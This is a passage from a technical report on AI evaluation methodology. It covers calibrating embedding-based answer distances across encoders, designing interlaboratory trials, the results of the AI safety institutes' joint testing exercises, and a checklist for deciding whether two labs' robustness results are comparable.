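| Model | Rescaled with its own floor | Rescaled with a common floor of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.04/0.80 = 0.05 | 0.04/0.80 = 0.05 |
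| Erratic | 0.03/0.62 = 0.05 | 0.21/0.80 = 0.26 |

Separate floors make the models look equally robust because they subtract each model's own randomness, but a user who rewords a question will see much larger changes from the erratic model. Separate floors are appropriate for measuring how much change the perturbation adds beyond random variation. To compare how consistent the models are for users, a laboratory should use one floor per encoder and report each model's repeat distance separately.

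The ceiling also depends on the texts used to calculate it. Answers to unrelated train questions, such as "145 minutes" and "90 minutes", are all short phrases about time, so their average distance may be small. If A calculated its ceiling from these answers and B from a mixture of recipes, poems and computer code, B's ceiling would be higher and its rescaled distances lower, even with the same encoder. Both laboratories should use the same public texts for the ceiling, similar in length to the test answers.

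A narrow range also magnifies errors. If both floors in the first table were 0.01 too low, correcting them would lower the wide encoder's result by 0.01 and the narrow encoder's by nearly 0.03. Some rescaled distances will be negative, because answers to a perturbed prompt are sometimes closer together than repeated answers usually are. The laboratory should keep these values, because replacing them with zero would raise the average.

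A floor and a ceiling fix only the ends of the scale. Two encoders can still give different values in between, just as two thermometers that match at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ at room temperature.

### Calibration maps fitted to human ratings

A calibration map corrects the middle of the scale as well. To make one, a laboratory collects pairs of texts that people have rated for similarity, calculates their cosines with its encoder, and fits an increasing function that predicts the ratings from the cosines. The simplest map in Tacheny's study is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

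calibrated similarity = 1/(1 + e^−(a × cosine + b))

The fitting procedure chooses a and b to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. A larger a makes the curve steeper, and the calibrated similarity is 0.5 when the cosine is −b/a. The calibrated distance is 1 minus the calibrated similarity.

Suppose the wide and narrow encoders have these fictional maps:

| Encoder | a | b | Cosine | Calibrated similarity |
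|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 6 | −3.3 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Narrow | 20 | −17 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The narrow encoder gives the higher cosine but the lower calibrated similarity. Both maps always increase, so they keep the order of pairs within each encoder. The curve can also give different results from a straight line. For the distances of 0.25 and 0.12 in the earlier example, these maps give 0.23 and 0.35, while the floor-and-ceiling formula gave 0.25 and 0.50.

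### Why to map each pair before averaging

Because the map is curved, a laboratory has to apply it to each pair of answers before averaging. Suppose a laboratory tests two language models with the narrow encoder. For one model, every pair of answers has a cosine of 0.90. For the other, half the pairs have a cosine of 1.00 and half have 0.80. The average cosine is 0.90 for both.

| Model | Map applied to the average cosine | Average of the mapped pairs |
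|---|---|---|
| All pairs at 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Half at 1.00, half at 0.80 | 0.73 | (0.95 + 0.27)/2 = 0.61 |

Applying a calibration map to an average hides the difference between a model that always changes its answers a little and one that changes half of them a lot, so nobody can convert A's and B's published averages this way. The laboratories need to publish the cosine of every pair or calculate the calibrated distances themselves.

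### What calibration achieved in Tacheny's test

Tacheny fitted maps on 5,749 rated pairs and tested them on the other 1,379. Besides the sigmoid, Tacheny used beta calibration, which has three parameters, and isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing step function.

The table gives two measures of success, calibration error and precision. To calculate the calibration error, Tacheny sorted the pairs into ten groups by score and took the difference between the average score and the average human rating in each group. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Precision is the share of pairs scoring at least 0.8 that people also rated at least 0.8. The calibrated columns give the range over the three maps.

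| Encoder | Error, raw | Error, calibrated | Precision, raw | Precision, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 | 0.014–0.018 | 67.2% | 78.9–83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.084 | 0.024–0.026 | 63.9% | 84.9–85.0% |
| all-mpnet | 0.042 | 0.038–0.039 | 73.4% | 78.9–80.6% |
| bge-base | 0.220 | 0.022–0.025 | 52.3% | 83.1–84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.354 | 0.013–0.017 | 29.6% | 83.1–85.9% |
| gte-base | 0.359 | 0.021–0.022 | 29.0% | 78.9–82.8% |

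The average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair also fell, from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. The precision figures are the most convincing evidence, because a map that gave every pair the average rating would have almost no calibration error and no gap between encoders but could not pick out the similar pairs.

The remaining gap comes from pairs that the encoders rank in different orders. Suppose one encoder gives pair P a higher cosine than pair Q, and another gives Q the higher cosine. Increasing maps preserve both orders, so the rescaled scores can't match for both pairs. Tacheny found such reversals in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons between two pairs, depending on the two encoders.

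Calibration may help less in robustness tests, because most of the reduction in the gap between encoders came from sentences with different meanings, and a model's answers before and after a mild perturbation are often near-paraphrases. For near-paraphrases, the encoders' raw scores were only 0.080 apart on average, and after calibration the gap was between 0.047 and 0.100 across the whole scale. Individual distances could still differ between encoders by about as much as the effect a laboratory wants to measure, so the laboratory should average over many items and check the result with a second encoder.

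The sigmoid has a particular problem with very similar texts. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the highest calibrated similarity it can produce is 1/(1 + e^−(a + b)). With the fictional maps, this limit is 0.94 for the wide encoder and 0.95 for the narrow one. Two identical answers would therefore be 0.06 or 0.05 apart. In Tacheny's test, no pair reached 0.9 with the sigmoid. Beta calibration avoids this limit:

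calibrated similarity = 1/(1 + e^−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))), where u = (cosine + 1)/2

As the cosine approaches 1, the last term grows without limit and the calibrated similarity approaches 1. This makes beta calibration the better choice when many answers don't change at all. Isotonic regression can reach 1 too, but it needs more rated pairs and maps some different cosines to the same score.

### Whose ratings set the scale

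Tacheny then applied the maps, without refitting them, to two datasets whose raters had received different instructions. In SICK-R, raters judged how related two sentences were. In STR-2022, raters repeatedly chose the most and least related of four sentence pairs. Calibrated scores were too low for every encoder, with errors between 0.064 and 0.140. For paraphrase-mpnet, calibration raised the error on STR-2022 from 0.031 to about 0.12.

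The encoders still agreed with one another. Their average gap fell from 0.169 to between 0.074 and 0.078 on SICK-R, and from 0.232 to between 0.081 and 0.085 on STR-2022. So two laboratories can use maps fitted on the same ratings to compare their distances, even if they can't interpret a calibrated similarity of 0.8 as the rating people would give those texts. Tacheny suggests that related sentences need not say the same thing, which would explain why relatedness ratings were higher. But the sentences changed along with the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

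Model answers may differ from the STS Benchmark even more than these datasets do. Only 15 of the 2,758 texts in the benchmark's test set have more than one sentence, while a chatbot's comments on a business plan may run to several paragraphs. For the flattery test, A and B should therefore collect their own ratings of pairs of answers, for example by asking people whether the two answers give the same overall judgement of the plan. They should fit each encoder's map on some of these pairs and check it on the rest.

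Without ratings, a laboratory could follow Talukder and colleagues, who set a separate cosine threshold for each encoder from the distribution of its scores. This makes accept-or-reject decisions easier to compare, but it doesn't provide a scale for distances.

### Aligning the embedding spaces

All the remedies described so far leave the embeddings unchanged. Other methods alter them or translate them from one encoder to another.

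| Method | What it needs | What it preserves | What researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | many texts in one encoder | neither cosines nor their order | similarity ratings, classification |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | the same texts in both encoders | every distance within each encoder | search, film recommendations |
| Relative representations | the same reference texts in both encoders | cosines with the reference texts | word matching, joining parts of different networks |
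| Unpaired translation | different texts in each encoder | approximate positions of texts | text matching, recovery of private information |

None of these tests measured how far a perturbation moves a model's answers.

### Whitening

Whitening tries to correct the crowding of embeddings into a narrow cone. It moves the average embedding to zero, rotates the coordinates until they are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) gives the formula as:

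whitened embedding = (x − m) U D^(−1/2)

Here m is the average embedding, the columns of U are the new coordinate directions, and D contains the variance in each direction. After this transformation, every coordinate has a variance of 1.

An encoder might produce embeddings with two uncorrelated coordinates, an average of (3, 0), and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The embeddings (4, 0.1) and (4, −0.1) then have a cosine of 0.999. Subtracting the average gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Whitening has made a deviation of 0.1 in the second coordinate count as much as a deviation of 1 in the first. This helps if the second coordinate carries meaning, but hurts if it is mostly noise.

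The evidence suggests that whitening often does harm. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tested eight models on seven classification datasets. Whitening lowered every model's average accuracy, by 2.5 to 15.2 points. There was one small exception among the 56 combinations of model and dataset, although the paper describes the decline as universal. On similarity ratings, whitening helped BERT and LLaMA, which were not trained specifically to compare sentences, but generally did not help encoders that were. *Just Rank* (2022) had already found that whitening and related methods improved results on similarity tasks but had no clear effect, or a harmful one, on other tasks.

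Laboratories now usually use contrastively trained encoders, whose training already spreads embeddings out. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) applied whitening to one such encoder, SimCSE. Without whitening, SimCSE's average correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100, was 76.25. It fell to 68.55 with the usual version of whitening and to 72.11 with another, but rose to 77.47 with a milder version that whitens groups of coordinates.

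Whitening also depends on the texts used to calculate the average and the variances, so A and B would need to share a large set of texts. If an encoder's embeddings have 768 coordinates, 400 texts leave at least 369 directions with no variance, and the formula would divide by zero. A laboratory can avoid this by keeping only the directions with the most variance, as *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) does when selecting training data. But A and B would then have to agree on how many directions to keep, and the distances would depend on that choice.

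### Orthogonal Procrustes

Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection that brings one encoder's embeddings as close as possible to another's. The laboratory embeds the same texts with both encoders and stores the results as the columns of matrices X and Y. It then finds the matrix Q that minimises ‖QX − Y‖ subject to QᵀQ = I, which ensures that Q changes no lengths or angles. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ.

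Q preserves every distance, which is a drawback for A and B. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96. A quarter turn moves them to (−4, 3) and (−3, 4), whose cosine is still 0.96. If A rotated its embeddings to match B's encoder, its published distance would still be 0.20. Procrustes lets a laboratory compare an embedding from one encoder with an embedding from another, but it doesn't put the distances within each encoder on a common scale.

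Comparing embeddings across encoders could still help if A had kept only embeddings of the original answers and B only embeddings of the perturbed ones. *When Embedding Models Meet* (Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the two encoders' dot products for the same pairs of texts differ by a root mean square of at most δ, the average squared distance between aligned embeddings is at most √(2D) × δ, where D is the number of coordinates.

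This guarantee is weak for large embeddings. With 768 coordinates and a δ of 0.05, the limit is 1.96. Two unrelated embeddings of length 1 have a squared distance of 2, so the limit guarantees almost nothing. The encoders in Tacheny's study typically differed by more than 0.05. Actual alignment can be much better than the guarantee, and Maystre and colleagues report large improvements in text search when documents and queries come from different encoders. But finding the right document requires less precision than measuring a small change in an answer.

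*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists further limits of Procrustes. Both encoders must produce embeddings with the same number of coordinates, the two sets of embeddings must be linearly related, and the laboratory must know which embeddings correspond.

### Relative representations

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compare embeddings that can have different numbers of coordinates. They choose a set of reference texts, called anchors, and describe every other text by the cosine similarity between its embedding and each anchor's. With 300 anchors, any encoder gives 300 numbers per text. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the embeddings doesn't change these numbers, but shifting them all by the same vector does.

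The researchers compared about 20,000 words in FastText and Word2Vec, two older encoders for single words. The two embeddings of each word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01 before conversion and 0.86 afterwards. When the researchers listed a word's ten nearest neighbours in each encoder, 34% to 39% of all the words in either list appeared in both, or about five or six shared neighbours. So the method recovered much of the common structure, but even close neighbours often differed.

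Relative representations also don't correct for a narrow range of cosines. Suppose a wide encoder gives two texts cosines of (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) with three anchors, and a narrow encoder compresses each value c to 0.7 + 0.3c. The cosine between the two lists is 0.43 for the wide encoder and 0.98 for the narrow one. Using the correlation between the lists instead would remove this difference, since shifting and rescaling all the values in the same way doesn't change their correlation. It would not remove a nonlinear difference between the encoders' cosines.

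The choice of anchors also affects the result. Moschella and colleagues recommend choosing anchors that represent the data well, for example by including every class in a classification task. A and B would need to use the same anchors in the same order, and the anchors should resemble the answers they want to compare.

### Do encoders share a common geometry?

Procrustes and relative representations work best when different encoders arrange texts similarly. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis conjectures that neural networks in general converge on a shared representation as they become more capable. If this were true of distances between texts, laboratories would need less calibration as encoders improved.

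Two recent studies suggest that this convergence is limited. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compares similarity scores with those from randomly shuffled data, because larger models can appear more alike for statistical reasons. After this correction, models still placed the same items close together, but there was little evidence that their overall geometry converged.

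*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of agreement. Models may agree only on which items are related, or also on the distances between them. The researchers found that vision and language models agreed strongly on relations, including the links that connect the whole collection of items. Agreement weakened as they required the distances to match more closely.

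The study's stricter tests require more precision than a robustness laboratory needs. These tests multiply the credit for each shared relation by e^(−|difference in log distance|/τ), where a smaller τ is stricter. At the moderate setting of τ = 0.01, a 1% difference in distance reduces the credit to 37%, and a 10% difference reduces it to almost nothing. A laboratory might accept errors of 10%. The study therefore shows that distances don't match very closely, but its moderate and strict results can't show whether they match closely enough for robustness measurement. The experiments also compared image or video encoders with text encoders, not text encoders with each other.

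### Translation without shared texts

Jha and colleagues developed vec2vec for cases in which nobody has the same text embedded with both encoders. It trains a small network to translate embeddings into a shared space and out again. During training, the network has to meet several conditions:

- A separate network should be unable to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding should return to its starting point after a trip to the shared space or to the other encoder's space.
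- Translation should preserve the dot products between pairs of embeddings.

In tests on 20 translations between five encoders, the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the true one ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The translated embedding was closest to the right text among 8,192 candidates in 82% to 100% of cases. On medical records, which differed greatly from the training texts, this share fell to 1% for two translations. Jha and colleagues normally trained on a million texts per encoder. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts.

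A cosine of 0.80 with the true embedding means an error of 0.20 in cosine distance, as large as the whole distance A published. Some of the error might cancel out when a laboratory compares two translated answers, but the laboratory would have to test this. A method can also average a high cosine and still fail to find the right text. For translation from GTR to E5, vec2vec and a simpler matching method both averaged a cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec found the right text 84% of the time and the simpler method almost never did.

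Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, criticises vec2vec as unstable and needing too much computation, and replaces it with a linear transformation. The new method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. The new method found the right text in 96% to 100% of cases, but the average cosine with the true embedding was only 0.49 to 0.71. These cosines are low partly because the method subtracts the average embedding, which makes up about 30% to 70% of each vector's length. Even when matching is nearly perfect, the translated embeddings are too far from the true ones for a laboratory to assume that translation preserves small distances.

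A and B have little reason to use unpaired translation, since both can embed the same public texts and fit a translation to known pairs. But unpaired translation makes it risky for a laboratory to share embeddings of private test items in place of the texts. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails and recovered some information from up to 80% of them, without access to the original encoder. A and B should therefore protect the embeddings of private items as carefully as the items themselves, and exchange only the distances.

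## Comparing results from several laboratories

In an interlaboratory trial, several laboratories measure the same model, so any disagreement must come from their methods or from chance. If A and B had taken part in one before publishing, they would have known how large a gap to expect between their results for the same model.

### How a trial works

A coordinator, preferably one with no model of its own to promote, can run a trial in five steps:

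1. The coordinator chooses an anchor model, a fixed model that every laboratory measures. An open-weight model is safest, because no company can update or withdraw it. Its accuracy should be well away from 0% and 100%.
2. The coordinator sends every laboratory the same items, perturbation set and summary statistic, and lists the choices that laboratories may make for themselves.
3. Each laboratory runs the whole test several times without seeing the others' results, and estimates its own error.
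4. Each laboratory submits its raw records, including exact inputs, outputs and scores. If it later corrects a bug, the coordinator publishes the results from before and after the correction.
5. The coordinator calculates how much the results vary between laboratories beyond each one's own error.

The choices in step 2 determine what the trial measures. If every laboratory ran identical software, the results would differ only because of hardware, hosting and chance. If each used its own harness and scoring code, the trial would show how much those choices can change a published result.

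Step 3 matters because a single run can be badly misleading. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes an estimated effect that went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points between nominally identical repetitions. It recommends not reporting improvements smaller than the spread of the repeats. This is a sensible precaution, but the spread is a range, so unlike a standard error, it grows with the number of runs. A laboratory that repeats its test more often therefore needs a larger improvement before it can report one.

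### Five laboratories, one model

Suppose five laboratories measure the anchor's mean accuracy over the perturbation set and get 71%, 73%, 74%, 76% and 76%, each with a standard error of 1.0 points. The mean is 74, and the variance of the results is:

(9 + 1 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.5

The divisor is 4 rather than 5 because the coordinator estimated the mean from the same five results. Each laboratory's own error contributes 1.0² = 1.0 to the variance. The remaining 3.5 is variance between laboratories, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the laboratories had no biases, chance alone would scatter the results this much in about one trial in 800.

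"Reproducibility variance" can mean different things, so readers should check which meaning a publication uses. Under the ISO standard, it is the total variance, here 4.5. In Gauge R&R, another family of studies of measurement precision, it is only the variance between laboratories, here 3.5, according to *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026).

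A coordinator can also subtract the wrong standard error. All five laboratories used the same items, so an unusually hard set would lower every result without adding to the differences between them. The standard error should therefore include only the randomness of repeated runs. If the test had 400 items and the laboratories used the formula for independent right-or-wrong scores, each would report a standard error of 2.2 points. The coordinator would subtract its square, 4.8, from 4.5, get a negative number, and wrongly conclude that the laboratories agree.

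A reader can tell two models apart at the 95% level if their scores differ by at least 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which is calculated from the variances.

| Where the two models are measured | Variance of the difference | Standard error | Gap required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory, same bias for both models | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| Different laboratories | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9.0 | 3.0 points | 5.9 points |

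If one model scores 78% and another 74%, the difference is clear if the same laboratory measured both, but not if a different laboratory measured each. If every laboratory ran its test four times as many times, the smallest clear difference would halve to 1.4 points within one laboratory but fall only to 5.4 points between two.

These gaps apply to mean accuracy. The coordinator has to repeat the calculation for the mean drop, because a bias that lowers the original and perturbed scores equally does not change the drop.

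### When a laboratory's bias does not cancel

The figure of 2.8 points holds only if the laboratory's bias is the same for both models. B's scoring rule, for example, penalises a model that writes "2 hours 25 minutes, or 145 minutes" but not one that writes "145 minutes", so comparing two such models in B's laboratory would not remove the bias.

Suppose that, of the between-laboratory variance of 3.5, 2.0 comes from biases that affect all models equally and 1.5 from biases specific to each pair of laboratory and model. The variance of a difference within one laboratory is then 2 × (1.0 + 1.5) = 5.0, and the required gap rises from 2.8 to 4.4 points. A trial needs at least two anchor models to separate the two kinds of bias, because the coordinator can then check whether each laboratory's results are high or low by the same amount on all of them.

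A laboratory can use an anchor to correct its results only if the same assumption holds. The laboratory that got 71% for the anchor was 3 points below the mean of the trial. If it measures a new model at 68%, it could add 3 points and report 71%. Two laboratories that both correct their results this way are in effect comparing how far each new model's score is from the anchor's.

The correction adds the error of the anchor measurements, so four errors now enter the comparison instead of two:

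| | All bias is common to every model | 1.5 of the variance is specific to each model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap required without correction | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Gap required with correction | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |

In the second column, the correction makes the comparison slightly worse because it removes the common bias but adds the bias specific to the anchor. Anchors are therefore most useful when they resemble the models under test in accuracy and style of reply, and when several anchors give about the same correction. The three implementations of MMLU that Hugging Face compared would not meet the second condition, since one of them lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones.

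### Why five laboratories are too few

The required gap of 5.9 points is correct only if the variance is exactly 4.5. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for that variance runs from 1.6 to 37, which corresponds to a required gap between 3.5 and 17 points. Replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the multiplier for a variance estimated from five results, raises the required gap from 5.9 to 8.3 points.

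A single laboratory can also change the required gap. Without the laboratory that got 71%, the variance would be 2.25 and the required gap would be 4.2 points. With 20 laboratories and the original variance, the confidence interval for the required gap would narrow to between 4.5 and 8.6 points.

Even a trial with 20 laboratories would represent only laboratories that volunteer. These may be more careful than the average publisher of a benchmark result, and if most of them use the same evaluation harness, their results will agree more closely than those of laboratories in general.

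### The first joint exercise of the AI institutes

The closest attempts come from the international network of government AI institutes. In a pilot exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. All three ran GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

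| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD2.0 score (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 | four solved examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 | no examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 | no examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, yet their first results differed by more than 5 points. They shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how they extracted answers and how long they let the model write, details that readers could not learn from a published score. After debugging, the variance of the three results fell from 11.5 to 0.8.

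The final agreement may look better than it should, though, because a laboratory has more reason to look for bugs when its result stands out than when it happens to agree with the others. A coordinator should therefore publish the uncorrected results too. The institutes also discussed registering their methods in advance.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts, and their scores spanned 9.4 points. The US institute had spent extra time optimising its prompt, but that prompt also asked for reasoning, so we can't tell how much each choice contributed to the difference. The institutes suggested reporting the distribution of scores over several prompting strategies, which is close to a robustness measurement.

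### Later exercises

The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, as the department explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

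*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the third exercise. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the main tests, and the other institutes translated tasks and marked the transcripts. This design can show whether people and judge models agree, and they often did not. One judge model disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. But because one institute ran the main tests, the exercise could not show how much test results vary between institutes.

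In the part on cybersecurity, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open-source models on two sets of hacking challenges. They started from shared baseline settings, then each institute varied different parameters, including temperature, the token limit, the available tools and the agent's prompt. Dividing the work saved effort, but it mixed the effect of each setting with the effect of the institute that tested it. The researchers' statistical model has terms for the settings but none for the institute.

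Changing the agent prompt was the closest these exercises came to a perturbation. Two alternative prompts added reasoning instructions, and one of them also included a solved example. On the easier set of challenges, one model's success rate fell from 67.5% to about 62% with both alternatives, and the other's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with one and 50.8% with the other. The prompt had no significant effect in the statistical model. The alternatives changed what the agent was told to do, so they were not meaning-preserving perturbations.

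In the exercise, the instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Every laboratory that used this item would have had the same error, so comparing their results would not have exposed it. Signs of faults in the test environment, such as an unavailable website, appeared in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The environment can therefore bias each model's results differently.

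### Two institutes with independent software

The best evidence on differences between laboratories comes from a trial involving only two. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the Singapore and Korean institutes tested the same three models on the same 12 office tasks, such as answering a customer or preparing a public report. They checked whether the agents completed each task correctly and handled private data safely. Both institutes used the same criteria and judge model and ran every task ten times per model, but each built its own software.

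The table gives the share of correctness criteria that each model met on the six tasks that Korea designed.

| Model | Measured by Singapore | Measured by Korea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% | +3.8 points |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% | −9.0 points |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% | −15.5 points |

Model A came last in Singapore and first in Korea. The differences also show how an anchor can fail. With model A as the anchor, the institutes would have concluded that Korea's results were 3.8 points too high. Subtracting 3.8 points from Korea's result for model C would have widened the gap between the institutes from 15.5 to 19.3 points.

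Part of the disagreement may come from a rule about unfinished runs. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs on these tasks because they reached a step limit, and 8 of the 17 were model C's. Korea left out none. If Singapore had counted its unfinished runs as failing every criterion, model C would have scored 79.0% and the gap would have shrunk to about 5 points. But the gap for model A would have grown to 9 points, so the rule can't explain all of the disagreement.

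The institutes' software also differed in other ways. Both used a language model to play the user, but Singapore's agents talked to it directly, while Korea's had to call it as a tool. Some of Singapore's tools simulated services that Korea ran live. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept these differences to see which findings would hold under both set-ups, and did not test each difference separately. One finding that held was that model B handled data most safely, on both institutes' tasks and in both institutes' tests.

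None of these exercises had several laboratories measure the same model with a shared set of meaning-preserving perturbations. They show that using independent set-ups can change ordinary scores by 5 to 15 points, but not how much it changes the drop in score caused by a typo or a paraphrase.

### What official documents ask for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance on when to standardise prompts, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), still cited the draft in July, which suggests NIST had not yet replaced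 it with a final version.

The draft concentrates on capability, though NIST notes that many of its practices also apply to robustness. Researchers at Princeton asked for more in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They want NIST to treat reliability as an aim of its own, and to recommend:

- running each task several times (they use five runs), where the draft presents the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty
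- testing reworded prompts, altered data formats and faults such as failed connections
- reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task, and how they change under perturbation
- releasing transcripts, so that others can check how an agent reached its result

The researchers support these requests with tests of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. They also found that wrong answer keys distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy. They describe their findings as preliminary, and the framework they recommend to NIST is their own. Their requests would make one laboratory's results much more informative, but the researchers do not ask for a comparison between laboratories.

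The Safety and Security chapter of Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign voluntarily, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model's behaviour and not a fault in the test, such as B's scoring rule. External validity means that results from test conditions carry over to real ones, so B would need evidence that users misspell three words in a short question. Reproducibility could mean agreement between laboratories, as it does for ISO, or only repeatability within one laboratory, and the term doesn't specify how close the results must be. The joint exercises suggest that agreement between laboratories is much harder to achieve than repeatability within one.

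The network's members agree that evaluations should be repeatable and include estimates of uncertainty. According to UK AISI, they have not agreed on how flexible report templates should be or what evaluators should share.

### The case against strict standardisation

Laboratories can make their results comparable by all running the same test in the same way, but one objection is the cost. With 400 items in four versions and five runs each, a laboratory needs 8,000 model calls for one anchor model, and five laboratories need 40,000 before anyone has tested a new model. Outside evaluators often have small budgets, and the network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. However, a laboratory only has to measure an anchor again when its method changes, and it can start small. UK AISI reports that France's evaluation institute recommends starting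 with light tests and running deeper ones if the results could affect a decision.

Unequal access is harder to solve, since outside laboratories often can't see a model's hidden reasoning or output probabilities. A standard that requires full access would exclude most laboratories, while one that requires only the access everyone has would leave out some of the most useful evidence. Companies have recently promised outside evaluators more access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. One reasonable arrangement is for every laboratory to run a core test through the public interface, so that those results stay comparable regardless of who has more access, and for laboratories with more access to report further results separately.

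A fixed set-up may also suit some models badly. Seah and colleagues recommend quick trials to find good settings for each model before a full evaluation, because the two models in the cybersecurity tests reacted differently to temperature. Their detailed results and their list of key findings are inconsistent about which model got worse as temperature rose. The network's rule is to standardise scoring but not always prompts, which allows for such tuning. A trial can also include both fixed and tuned settings. If two laboratories agree under fixed settings but disagree when each tunes its own, the tuning is the likely cause.

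Finally, companies can train on a standard test, or release the model version that does best on it. Private variants, secret seeds and central testing on hidden data all help. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary NIST programme of this kind, called AITE, which tests models that organisations submit. NIST plans to begin with a limited number of models and tasks, and has cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from early results. Using a central tester removes the differences between laboratories, but nobody would discover the tester's bias unless other laboratories tested some of the same models.

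Any strict standard carries a similar risk, since laboratories can all share an error like the misnamed file. The strongest case is for standardising the perturbation set, the scoring and the records, while leaving at least some laboratories to build their own software. Laboratories can then trace disagreements to their source, and agreement between them is better evidence because they are less likely to share a software error.

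### Judging a published comparison

A reader who finds two laboratories' results side by side can reach one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | What the reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Comparable | how many points separate the results, within a stated margin |
| Comparable in ranking only | whether the laboratories agree on which models are more robust |
| Not comparable | nothing about the size or direction of the difference |

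These questions lead to a verdict if the reader takes them in order:

1. Did both laboratories measure the same quantity? A fall in accuracy and a distance between answers are not comparable. If only the summary statistic differs, recalculate it from the published scores.
2. Did they use the same items and the same version of the perturbation set? For a broad claim about users' wording, random samples from the same population will also do. If not, go to question 7.
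3. Did they use the same prompt path? If only the scoring rule differs, apply one rule to both sets of saved outputs. If other steps differ, go to question 7, unless a trial has measured how much such differences matter.
4. If the results are distances, did the laboratories use the same encoder or a common scale? If not, go to question 7.
5. Did both publish standard errors that match their claim? If not, and the item-level scores are not available either, go to question 7.
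6. Has a trial, an anchor model or a successful replay shown how far apart the two laboratories are on the same model? If so, the results are comparable, and the reader can check whether the gap is larger than the margin. If not, go to question 7.
7. Did both laboratories test the same two or more models, each with one consistent method, and find differences larger than their own error? If so, the results are comparable in ranking only. If not, they are not comparable.

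The institutes' debugged results on GSM8K are comparable. Singapore's and Korea's results for data safety are comparable only in ranking. Both laboratories ranked model B first, but they measured different leads for it. A shared ranking covers only the models that both laboratories tested, and is little help in predicting where a new model would rank.

Laboratories A and B published falls in accuracy of 4 and 11 points. Part of the gap disappears at the first question, because A reported its mean fall and B its worst, and B's mean fall is 6 points. The comparison fails at the second question, because A misspelt one word per prompt and B misspelt three, and nothing shows that their paraphrases match. At question 7, the laboratories have no rankings to compare, because each tested only one model. The verdict is "not comparable". The distances of 0.20 and 0.35 are also not comparable, even after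 the laboratories embed all the answers with one encoder, because the answers still come from different perturbations.

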